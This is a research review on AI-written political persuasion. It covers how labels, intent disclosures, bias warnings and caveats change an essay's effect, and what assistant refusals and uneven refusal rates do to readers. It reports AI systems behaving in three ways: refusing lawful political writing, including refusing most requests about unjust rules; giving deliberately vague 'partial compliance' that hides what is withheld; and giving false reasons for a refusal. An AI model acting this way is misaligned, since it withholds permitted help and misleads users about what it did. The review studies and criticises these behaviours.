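The label's wording may have softened its effect, because "expert AI model" credits the AI with expertise as well as disclosing its role. The topics also differ from the camera debate. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they chose policies on which few people have firm views, to make any effect of the label easier to detect. Someone who already opposes police cameras may be more eager to find a reason to dismiss the essay.

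Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, also found no clear effect of labels on persuasion, this time in conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent one. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.06 points, and the study was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points either way. The label was nearly redundant here, because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

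AI labels do matter for some other kinds of content. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence only if a camera took it, whereas the figure of 962 arrests is equally true whether a person or an AI writes it. Health advice may fall somewhere in between, because readers who can't judge a medical claim have to rely more on who is making it. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Ji and Zhang found that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this.

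An essay about police cameras is more like the policy messages than like a photograph or medical advice, so an AI label would probably change its effect by less than a point or two.

### "Written to persuade you"

A third group in the British experiment saw the AI label and an intent disclosure. Before the conversation, a card warned them, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion," and named the policy the chatbot would argue for. The card also reproduced part of the chatbot's instructions and revealed that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal. A banner repeated the main warning throughout the conversation.

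Support rose by only 6.3 points in this group. After adjustment, the increase was 6.83 points smaller than with the AI label alone (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26). The disclosure's estimated effect was negative for all 60 policies and did not detectably depend on whether people already supported the policy.

People who saw the disclosure silently argued more with the chatbot and rated it about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, but they were not detectably angrier. They also agreed more that it had tried to manipulate them, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale. The average across the whole study was 2.80, which implies about 3.2 in this group. That is below the midpoint of 4, so even after reading the chatbot's instructions, the average person leaned towards saying that it had not tried to manipulate them.

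The disclosure had several parts, and the experiment can't show which mattered. Revealing that the chatbot was told to hide its goal may have been the most damaging, because it makes the chatbot look dishonest as well as partisan. A note on the camera essay couldn't reveal anything similar.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite earlier research in which disclosures worked when they told people something new but did little when the persuasive purpose was already obvious. A letter headed "Why we need police cameras at protests" is obviously meant to persuade, so disclosing that intent would probably reduce its effect by much less than half. The same disclosure could have more effect on readers of a slanted text that looks neutral, such as a briefing from an assistant whose operator has secretly told it to favour one side.

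A disclosure in a familiar format may also fail. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot steered shoppers towards certain books. Some shoppers got an explicit warning that it would promote products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside those products. The researchers judged that these notices were not enough to make people recognise the persuasion. Even after a full explanation, the vast majority were happy to keep the book they had chosen. Perhaps people have seen so many "Sponsored" labels that they no longer think about them. In that case, an intent disclosure could also become less effective if every AI essay carried one.

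### "The source is biased"

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that people can prompt language models "to persuade or manipulate" and that the models may present information selectively. The warning partly discloses intent, but it concerns language models in general and doesn't reveal the purpose of a particular conversation.

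In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked about either housing or one of 15 other political questions with a chatbot that usually argued against their view. Warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% overall. The reductions were modest in points, at 1.8 for housing and a little over 3 for the other questions. The chatbot probably didn't cause all of the change, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. Warnings can't prevent that, so they may have reduced the actual persuasion by more than 48%.

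In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model would argue for. This made no detectable difference (a reduction of 3.50 points compared with 3.23), presumably because the side becomes clear as soon as the model starts to argue.

The general warning could cover every AI essay without anyone assessing each one, but newspaper readers could apply it only if they knew that AI wrote the letter. An AI label that has no effect by itself might therefore help readers who have already learned to be wary of AI advocacy. These experiments did not test the label and the warning together.

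In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) used a partisan accusation instead. Their 2,144 American participants each believed at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as that trade deficits shrink a country's wealth. ChatGPT argued for the view most academic economists hold. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party, and information about his possible political ties.

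The stronger accusation made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive and the milder one 23% less. Without any message, 34.4% of people completely abandoned their misconception, compared with 22.1% of those who read the stronger accusation. People who read the accusation wrote more and argued more, but there was little evidence that they simply dismissed what ChatGPT told them.

Accusing ChatGPT of bias left people further from expert opinion, because ChatGPT was defending the economists' view. A bias warning makes accurate texts less persuasive as well as misleading ones. If an assistant attached such warnings only to essays for rights-restricting policies, it would weaken the case for those policies even if the essays were as accurate as the ones against them.

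### A warning with no clear effect

In the *Just the Facts* experiments, Costello and colleagues told 132 people in advance that an AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 among people who weren't told the AI's goal. After adjustment, the difference was 1.79 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The table compares this result with those of the other conversation studies. For the British and conspiracy studies, the percentages are the effect of the note divided by the change in opinion without the note.

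| Study | Note | Reduction in persuasion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Intent disclosure with the chatbot's instructions | 54% | 35% to 73% |
| Orchinik and Rand | General and specific warnings | 48% | 37% to 60% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Strong claim of partisan bias | 28% | 16% to 40% |
| Costello and colleagues | Statement that the AI would try to persuade | 16% | −23% to 56% |

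The conflict is therefore smaller than it first appears. Costello and colleagues estimate a probability of 97% or more that the AI kept at least half of its effect, so a reduction as large as the one in the British study is unlikely. A reduction of 28%, like the one from the partisan accusation, fits their data well.

If the results do differ, one possible reason is that conspiracy theories are about facts, which people can judge without trusting the AI. This can't be the whole explanation, because the economic misconceptions were also about facts, and the accusation still made the AI less persuasive. The chatbot in the British study relied on facts and evidence too. Trust in AI also mattered when the subject was a conspiracy theory. Across three experiments with 2,594 people, Costello and colleagues found that the AI's effect was about 2 points larger for each extra point of trust on a seven-point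 scale, though the AI still worked well on people with little trust.

The wording of the notes is a better explanation. A plain statement that the AI will try to change someone's mind doesn't suggest that it will cheat, whereas the more effective notes described hidden orders, selective information or loyalty to the other party. DiGiuseppe and Robison provide some direct evidence for this. In their study, both partisan accusations reduced persuasion significantly more than a message that ChatGPT's biases lean in no particular direction and that AI companies try to correct them. But nobody has compared the wordings from all four studies in one experiment, so differences in topic or model could also be responsible.

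All four studies used conversations, in which a suspicious person can challenge the chatbot and the chatbot can answer. A reader of the camera essay can only object silently or stop reading. Whether a warning should affect conversations or essays more is unclear, but older research shows that warnings can also weaken a fixed message.

### Forewarning

Psychologists use the term "forewarning" for a warning given before a persuasive message. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled 17 comparisons between people who received a message with a warning and people who received it without one. The warned people were less persuaded overall (d = −0.38) and in 94% of the comparisons. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 27 points, the overall difference is about 10 points.

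The 10 points are more than the whole effect of a typical AI-written message on policy, so they can't be applied directly to the camera essay. The share of the effect that a warning removes is a more sensible measure. In seven comparisons with people who had received no message, warned audiences still moved towards the message by d = 0.21. Adding the reduction from the warning suggests that the message would have had an effect of about 0.59 without it, so the warning removed nearly two-thirds of the effect. This estimate is rough because the figures come from partly different experiments, but it is consistent with the recent studies, in which a warning weakens persuasion without eliminating it.

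A warning can work by prompting people to think of counterarguments and reasons for their own view, or by making them resist because they dislike pressure (reactance). If it works by prompting thought, it should do more when the subject matters to people and less when they have no chance to think. Both predictions have some support. In a 1979 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, the effect of a warning was −1.32 when the issue had consequences for the participants and −0.17 when it didn't, though these groups were small. In three experiments where people did an unrelated task between the warning and the message, the warning produced no resistance.

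Warnings need attention to work, which may help explain why they failed to protect people writing with a slanted assistant, who were busy composing. This also suggests that a warning on the camera essay would most help a careful reader who plans to march, and least help someone scrolling on a phone.

The people in Wood and Quinn's experiments generally disagreed with the message beforehand, so the results are weak evidence about readers who already support the cameras. Wood and Quinn also left out studies in which the warning came after the message.

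### Doubts that come after the message

A note below the essay comes too late to prepare readers for its arguments, so it can only make them discount what they have just read. They may later remember the arguments better than the reason for doubting them. If the message becomes more influential over time as a result, psychologists call this a sleeper effect. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield noticed it when an army film had a larger effect on soldiers' opinions nine weeks after they saw it than after five days.

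Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled 72 data sets on messages that came with a reason for doubt, such as an unreliable source or a statement that the conclusion was false. Most of the messages were written, and they averaged about 510 words. On average, agreement rose slightly over the following weeks (d = 0.08), but it rose by the same amount among people who had received no message, so there was no general sleeper effect. Messages from credible sources lost influence over the same period (d = −0.21), so the gap between doubtful and credible messages narrowed.

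Where the doubt was placed made a large difference for some audiences. The table shows the average change in agreement over time (d), with increases as positive numbers.

| Circumstances | Doubt before the message | Doubt after the message |
|---|---|---|
| People received the message once | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| They received it more than once | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| They knew little or a moderate amount about the subject | −0.06 | 0.05 |
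| They knew a lot about it | 0.02 | 0.25 |

There was no sleeper effect when people were given a reason to doubt the message before they heard it. When the reason came afterwards, agreement clearly rose over time among people who had heard the message repeatedly or knew the subject well. A rise of 0.25 standard deviations is about 7 points if the standard deviation is 27. These people probably took in the arguments properly before they met the reason to doubt them, and then remembered the arguments while the doubt faded.

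The sleeper effect was also larger when the doubt had initially cancelled more of the message's influence, which makes sense because there was more influence to recover.

### A caveat underneath the camera essay

These findings allow a rough prediction. Suppose the essay alone raises support by 4 points and, as in earlier examples, half of that effect remains after a month. Suppose also that a note at the end initially removes 2 of the 4 points, but only a quarter of the note's effect remains after a month. Both assumptions about the note are guesses.

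Rise at first: 4 − 2 = 2 points

Rise after a month: (0.5 × 4) − (0.25 × 2) = 1.5 points

Without the note, the rise would be 4 points at first and 2 after a month. The note therefore reduces the rise by 2 points on the first day but by only half a point a month later. Support doesn't climb in the meantime, because the essay's effect fades too. At these rates of forgetting, it would climb only if the note had initially removed more than two-thirds of the essay's effect, and none of the notes in the conversation studies had an average effect that large. So a note at the end is likely to stop working, but less likely to be followed by a rise in support.

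This prediction fits an intent disclosure or a bias warning better than a caveat. Readers can easily separate "the AI is biased" from the subject and forget it. A caveat that cameras may scare people away from lawful protests is an argument about the cameras, so a reader may remember it as long as the arrest figures. A caveat that names an objection resembles a counterargument that the essay raises but doesn't answer, and unanswered counterarguments usually make a message slightly less persuasive. A vague caveat such as "this essay presents one side" contains no such argument, so its effect would probably fade sooner.

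Among older experiments, the closest to a test of caveats is Papageorgis's from 1963, which used messages that included reservations about their own conclusions. Kumkale and Albarracín estimate the later change at −0.09 for a message about finding oil and 0.24 for one about life expectancy in cities. Both estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from no change.

A newer study, *The Transparency Trap* (2026), tested placement by putting disclaimers above or below short texts about finance, health and AI. But the disclaimers used standard wording such as "This is general information, not financial advice", which names no objection, and the study measured trust instead of changes in opinion about a policy.

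Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to read the camera essay with no note, a caveat at the top or the same caveat at the bottom, then asking for their opinions again a month later. If opinions vary by about 16 points after adjusting for people's initial views, detecting a 2-point effect with 80% power would take about 1,000 readers per group, and detecting the half-point difference in the example above would take about 16,000.

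### Notes that stay in the chat

None of these notes can affect a newspaper's readers if the requester copies only the essay and leaves the note in the chat.

Suppose a caveat removes 2 of the essay's 4 points among people who see it, but only one published copy in ten includes it. If each copy has the same number of readers, the average rise among them is 3.8 points:

4 − (0.1 × 2) = 3.8

The one-in-ten figure is a guess because none of these studies measured how often people keep an assistant's notes when they copy a text.

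Some methods could carry information beyond the chat. Gallegos and colleagues mention watermarking, which hides a pattern in AI-written text that software can detect. A watermark that survived copying would show only that AI wrote the essay, and knowing that has made no difference to readers of policy messages. A newspaper could print its own note, but its editors would first have to find out where the letter came from. An assistant could write the caveat into the essay, but someone trying to win support for the cameras has a good reason to delete it.

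## Refusals and what they change for readers

If an assistant refuses to write a one-sided essay, a newspaper can't print that essay without its caveat. But the newspaper's readers see only what it prints instead, not the refusal, so the refusal changes their opinions only if the replacement is less persuasive or if nothing replaces the essay. Assistants also refuse some political requests far more often than others, which could skew which arguments readers see.

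### What replaces the essay

A simple formula gives the influence that a refusal averts:

influence averted = readers × (effect of the AI essay − effect of whatever replaces it)

Suppose a letter in favour of police cameras at protests would have 1,000 readers, and an AI-written version would raise their support by 4 points on average. The AI-written version would then have a total influence of 4,000 points.

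| After the refusal | Effect of the replacement | Influence averted |
|---|---|---|
| The requester writes an equally persuasive letter | 4 points | 0 |
| The requester writes a slightly weaker letter | 3 points | 1,000 |
| Another model writes an equally persuasive letter | 4 points | 0 |
| Nobody writes a letter | 0 points | 4,000 |

If a model refuses and the requester writes the letter instead, the effect on readers depends on how persuasive the requester is. In experiments, ordinary writers were about as persuasive as GPT-3, so a refusal by that model would have made almost no difference. Newer models are probably more persuasive than most people, so their refusals could make more difference. But someone who cares enough to write the letter alone may also be more persuasive than the average participant in an experiment.

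Someone whose request is refused can easily find another model, since several accepted nearly every request in the audit of Facebook posts. But the new model's essay could be less persuasive. In the experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, Grok 4 shifted about two-thirds as many people as Claude Sonnet 4.5 when both argued for a policy. If essays differed by the same ratio, switching from Claude to Grok would reduce a letter's effect on readers from 4 points to about 2.6.

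Nobody seems to have counted how often people who are refused take each of these routes. The nearest evidence comes from *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering* (2025). Of its 62 participants, 48 said that a model's failure to help did not affect their motivation and that they carried on with the task. Some of the others gave up on the model and either tried another method or stopped. The model had failed rather than refused, and these people were doing software work, so they probably had more reason to persist than someone with a passing wish to write to a newspaper.

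As a guess, suppose that 60 of every 100 refused requesters get an equally good letter from another model, 15 write a slightly weaker one and 25 give up. The average influence averted per reader is then:

(0.60 × 0) + (0.15 × 1) + (0.25 × 4) = 1.15 points

The refusals avert 29% of the influence the letters would have had, and nearly all of that reduction comes from the people who gave up. The earlier example of a town with 1,000 requests assumed that the 200 refused essays would have no influence. Under these assumptions, they would keep 71% of their influence, and the total effect on the town would be about 18% larger than in that example.

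Refusal works mainly by reducing the number of essays, because they take longer to write without AI. A person who would have spent two minutes on a letter may not spend two hours. In *Censored* (2018), a book about the Chinese internet, the political scientist Margaret Roberts argued that censorship often works this way, with small obstacles keeping many people from information that a determined person can still get.

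The extra work matters more for a campaign that wants 500 different letters, which would take people 1,000 hours to write at two hours each. That could end the campaign if every assistant refused. But if only one did, the organisers would have a strong reason to find another, and they could run a freely downloadable model on their own computers. A refusal by a single company is therefore most likely to stop the people with the least at stake.

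A refusal may also change the requester's views. A student who has to write an essay in favor of surveillance cameras, instead of handing in an AI's version unread, may persuade themselves to support the cameras.

### How requesters react

People dislike refusals, especially short ones. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of turning down a request in two studies, one about the technical limits of models and the other about policy restrictions. Participants found brief, unexplained denials more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than the other kinds. They generally appreciated denials that diverted them to something else.

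Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, added an option called partial compliance, which gives general information on the subject without the specific help the user wanted. Their 480 participants each rated eight exchanges with chatbots, on matters such as offensive language, privacy and false information. Before each exchange, the researchers asked the participant to imagine having either a harmless or a malicious motive. Compared with full compliance, partial compliance lowered ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Explanations and suggestions of a safer topic fell in between. The imagined motive made almost no difference, and whether the response matched people's expectations mattered most.

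A model that partially complied with the request for the camera essay might write a few general paragraphs about policing and public safety. This could avert more influence than a flat refusal, because a satisfied requester has no reason to try another model. If the requester published the vague version and it moved readers by 2 points, partial compliance would avert 2 points per reader, compared with 1.15 in the example above.

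However, partial compliance may be popular partly because people don't notice it. Zheng and colleagues defined it as a response that looks cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, with no statement that anything is being withheld. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes similar behavior in newer models such as GPT-5, whose answers sometimes imply compliance without doing what the user asked. An assistant that says it won't write the essay and offers a list of arguments is more honest, and it lets the requester decide whether to go elsewhere.

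People also tire of frequent refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 exchanges each. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare but not when they were common. Refusals also did not make the system's other answers seem more accurate. People might react differently to a refusal on principle, because the study left out political questions and its refusals concerned questions the system supposedly could not answer. The paper cites earlier work that found a substantial penalty for refusals on ethical grounds.

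### Censorship and reactance

All of these studies measured what people thought of the assistant. No published study appears to have measured what people thought of a policy after an assistant refused to argue for it. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a paper about creative writing, notes that little research has looked at how people react to refusals tailored to a particular subject.

The closest evidence is half a century old and concerns censorship. In an experiment published in 1973, Stephen Worchel and Susan Arnold led students to expect a speech that took a certain position, then told some of them that a group had censored it. They described the censor to some students as a group people liked and to others as one people disliked. The researchers were testing two explanations for earlier findings that censored opinions gain support. One was that people move away from the views of a censor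 they dislike, in which case a popular censor should not have this effect, and the other was reactance, which any censor could provoke. Censorship tended to make the students more eager to hear the speech and to move their opinions towards its position, even though they had not heard it.

Someone whose request is refused might react as the students did and become surer that the cameras are a good idea. The comparison is loose, though, because the students lost the chance to hear someone else's speech, while the requester lost help with writing and can still make the argument. Readers usually don't know that an assistant refused anything, so they have nothing to react against. That could change if a newspaper reported that an AI won't defend the police.

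A useful experiment would randomly give requesters an essay, a flat refusal or a list of arguments, and measure their opinions afterwards. It would also follow them for a few days to see what they wrote or got from another model, and test those texts on readers. The follow-up matters more, because it would replace the guesses in the calculation above with data.

### Refusals that fall unevenly

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports how the Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on what Facebook, Instagram and Threads may publish, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. The Board asked each model for protest flyers and limericks criticising leaders, institutions and governments in ten places. Five enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom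 and the United States). The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The Board sent its requests from Australia, where all of this criticism is legal.

General caution about politics doesn't explain the gap between restrictive and permissive places. When the Board asked whether a government deserved support or was doing a good job, the models declined 41% of the time for both groups. For both groups, they also refused more than 90% of requests to justify or satirise violence. Refusal rates varied greatly between models. Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and limerick, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of the requests about restrictive places and 16% of those about permissive ones. Taiwan had an unusually high refusal rate for a permissive place.

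The explanations that came with the refusals were often wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, at least once with the explanation that it could not criticise any political leader in this way. But it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Users prefer a refusal with a reason, but a reason like this would mislead them about what the model will refuse to write.

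A flyer against a government that jails its critics usually argues for more liberty. These refusals therefore affected the pro-liberty side most, while the camera essay took the opposite side.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, varied the requests more systematically. They wrote 216 political requests on 18 subjects, six of which concerned civil liberties, including protest zones, data collection and campus-speech guidelines. Each subject appeared in every combination of three features: whether the user wanted to organise other people or write something alone, whether they supported or opposed the government's policy, and whether the setting was China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. All requests were for lawful, peaceful activity. Only the names of the cities and the government changed between settings.

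| Share of requests refused in English | Four Chinese models | Four American models | Two small downloadable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% | 36.8% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% | 22.2% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% | 22.2% |
| Organising other people | 59.7% | 15.0% | 48.6% |
| Writing alone | 32.6% | 0.5% | 5.6% |

The setting of a request had the largest effect on refusals, and the American models also refused more often when it was China. Collective action had the second-largest effect. The Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 23.6% of requests to write something supportive as an individual. This fits research finding that Chinese censors are less concerned with criticism than with people gathering. But the Chinese models also refused 41.7% of requests to write against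 the government as an individual, which involved no organising.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the Chinese models gave evasive answers more often, for example by referring the user to official channels. Such answers made up 23% of the political responses in Chinese and 2% in English, so counting only open refusals misses much of what these models withhold. The study can't show whether Chinese regulation caused any of this, because the models also differ in their training and design.

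The solo requests on campus speech are similar to a request for the camera essay. Each is for a personal essay for or against the government's guidelines, to appear in local newspapers, but the model is also told to answer each opposing argument fairly, so the result is a refutational two-sided message. Liu and colleagues don't report separate refusal rates for the civil-liberties subjects, but the American models refused so few solo requests of any kind that they would almost certainly write a camera essay that answered opposing arguments. This version tends to persuade readers most. A request for a purely one-sided essay might meet a few more refusals.

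### How uneven refusals tilt what people read

Suppose 100 people ask the Chinese models for an essay supporting a government policy and another 100 ask for one opposing it. At the refusal rates for writing alone, the models write about 76 supportive essays and 58 critical ones. If everyone who is refused gives up, 57% of the published essays support the government.

If all the essays have equally many readers and each moves its readers 4 points in its own direction, the average reader ends up about half a point closer to the government:

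(76 − 58) × 4 / 134 ≈ 0.5 points

With no refusals, the average would not have moved. Refusing 30% of requests on both sides would remove nearly as many essays in total but leave the balance unchanged. So the difference between the two refusal rates affects readers more than the overall rate does. If three-quarters of the people refused got an equally good essay elsewhere, the imbalance would also shrink, with the supportive share falling to about 51%.

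A shift of half a point is small, and someone who reads essays on both sides may not change their view at all. But as the Oversight Board points out, many companies build their products on the same few models, so the same tilt could appear in a writing app, a search tool and a school's homework assistant without anyone choosing it.

A company could deliberately create the reverse tilt by refusing to write essays that support rights-restricting policies while writing essays that oppose them. Readers would then see more of the case against police cameras and the case against quarantine during an epidemic.

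### The case for refusing some requests

One argument for refusing is about scale. After testing GPT-3's articles, Goldstein and his colleagues concluded that propagandists could use such models to produce convincing material with little effort. Somebody could have an assistant write 500 letters from invented residents who all want cameras at protests. Besides persuading readers, the letters would deceive them about how many of their neighbours agree. The best reply is that the harm comes from the volume and the false names, which a company can act on directly. It can limit an account that asks for hundreds of versions, as OpenAI's rule against targeted political manipulation might allow, and still let the assistant write one letter for someone who means to sign it.

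The second argument is about complicity, and it doesn't depend on whether another model would write the refused essay. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought George could still be right to decline, because people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. A company could give the same reason for not letting its model write an essay in favor of a policy the company considers oppressive.

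This works only if writing the essay is wrong in the first place, and a company can't show that just by noting that the policy narrows a liberty. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, criticise a similar shortcut. They asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, or that had a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the time. In most cases they discussed reasons the rule might not bind, but they often refused anyway. Pattison and colleagues call this a failure of moral reasoning. Their study is about breaking rules rather than defending policies, but the same criticism applies to an assistant that refuses every essay arguing for a restriction, because it treats a quarantine like a ban on opposition newspapers without asking whether either is justified.

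Some readers may be less able than others to resist a persuasive text. The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses this worry by banning AI systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in seriously harmful ways. Such vulnerability is a good reason to refuse to write an essay designed to frighten confused elderly people into giving up a legal right, but a weak reason to refuse to write a letter to a general newspaper, whose readers are mostly adults used to one-sided letters. The assistant also can't tell who will read the letter, so refusing in order to protect a few readers would withhold it from all of them.

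### The case against refusing

The Oversight Board holds that international human rights law gives political speech especially strong protection, and that a model's refusal to help with it may limit people's ability to take part in politics. The Board was defending criticism of governments, but a letter supporting a government's plan for cameras is political speech too. A defender of refusal can answer that freedom of speech has never included the right to a ghostwriter, and that the requester can still write the letter. This answer is strong for people who write well but weaker for someone writing in a second language, who loses much more from a refusal than a lobbying firm with its own writers does. The Board adds that companies have a responsibility to respect human rights under the United Nations' guiding principles for business, although these aren't legally binding.

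Another reason to write the essay is educational. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who know only their own side of a question don't properly understand even that side, and that they should hear the opposing case from those who believe it and put it as strongly as they can. A student who opposes police cameras therefore needs a good essay in favour of them, not a summary full of disclaimers. A list of arguments, which most assistants will supply, is better for a student practising composition, because turning it into an essay takes thought. But a debater who wants to practise answering a real opponent still needs the finished speech.

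*Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) raises the objection that companies would gain too much power. It calls refusal a "site of power" and argues that companies' opaque decisions and their management of their own risks shape it. A company whose assistant won't write a defense of police cameras has taken a position, usually without announcing it, on a lawful policy that voters and legislators are still debating. The reply is that a company can't avoid some influence, because an assistant that writes anything on request also affects public debate. A company could at least publish its rule and test whether the assistant applies it equally to both sides. The Board asks for part of this, a clear notice to the user whenever a law, a government request or a company policy has led to a refusal.

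The strength of this objection depends on the same facts as the replacement calculation. If one company refuses and its rivals don't, it has little power over the debate, but its refusals also prevent little influence on readers. Refusals would prevent much more if all the large companies refused the same essays and most requesters gave up, but a handful of firms would then be deciding which lawful policies ordinary people could get help to defend. For a policy as ordinary as police cameras at protests, that seems a lot to give up to spare readers a shift of a few points in their opinions.
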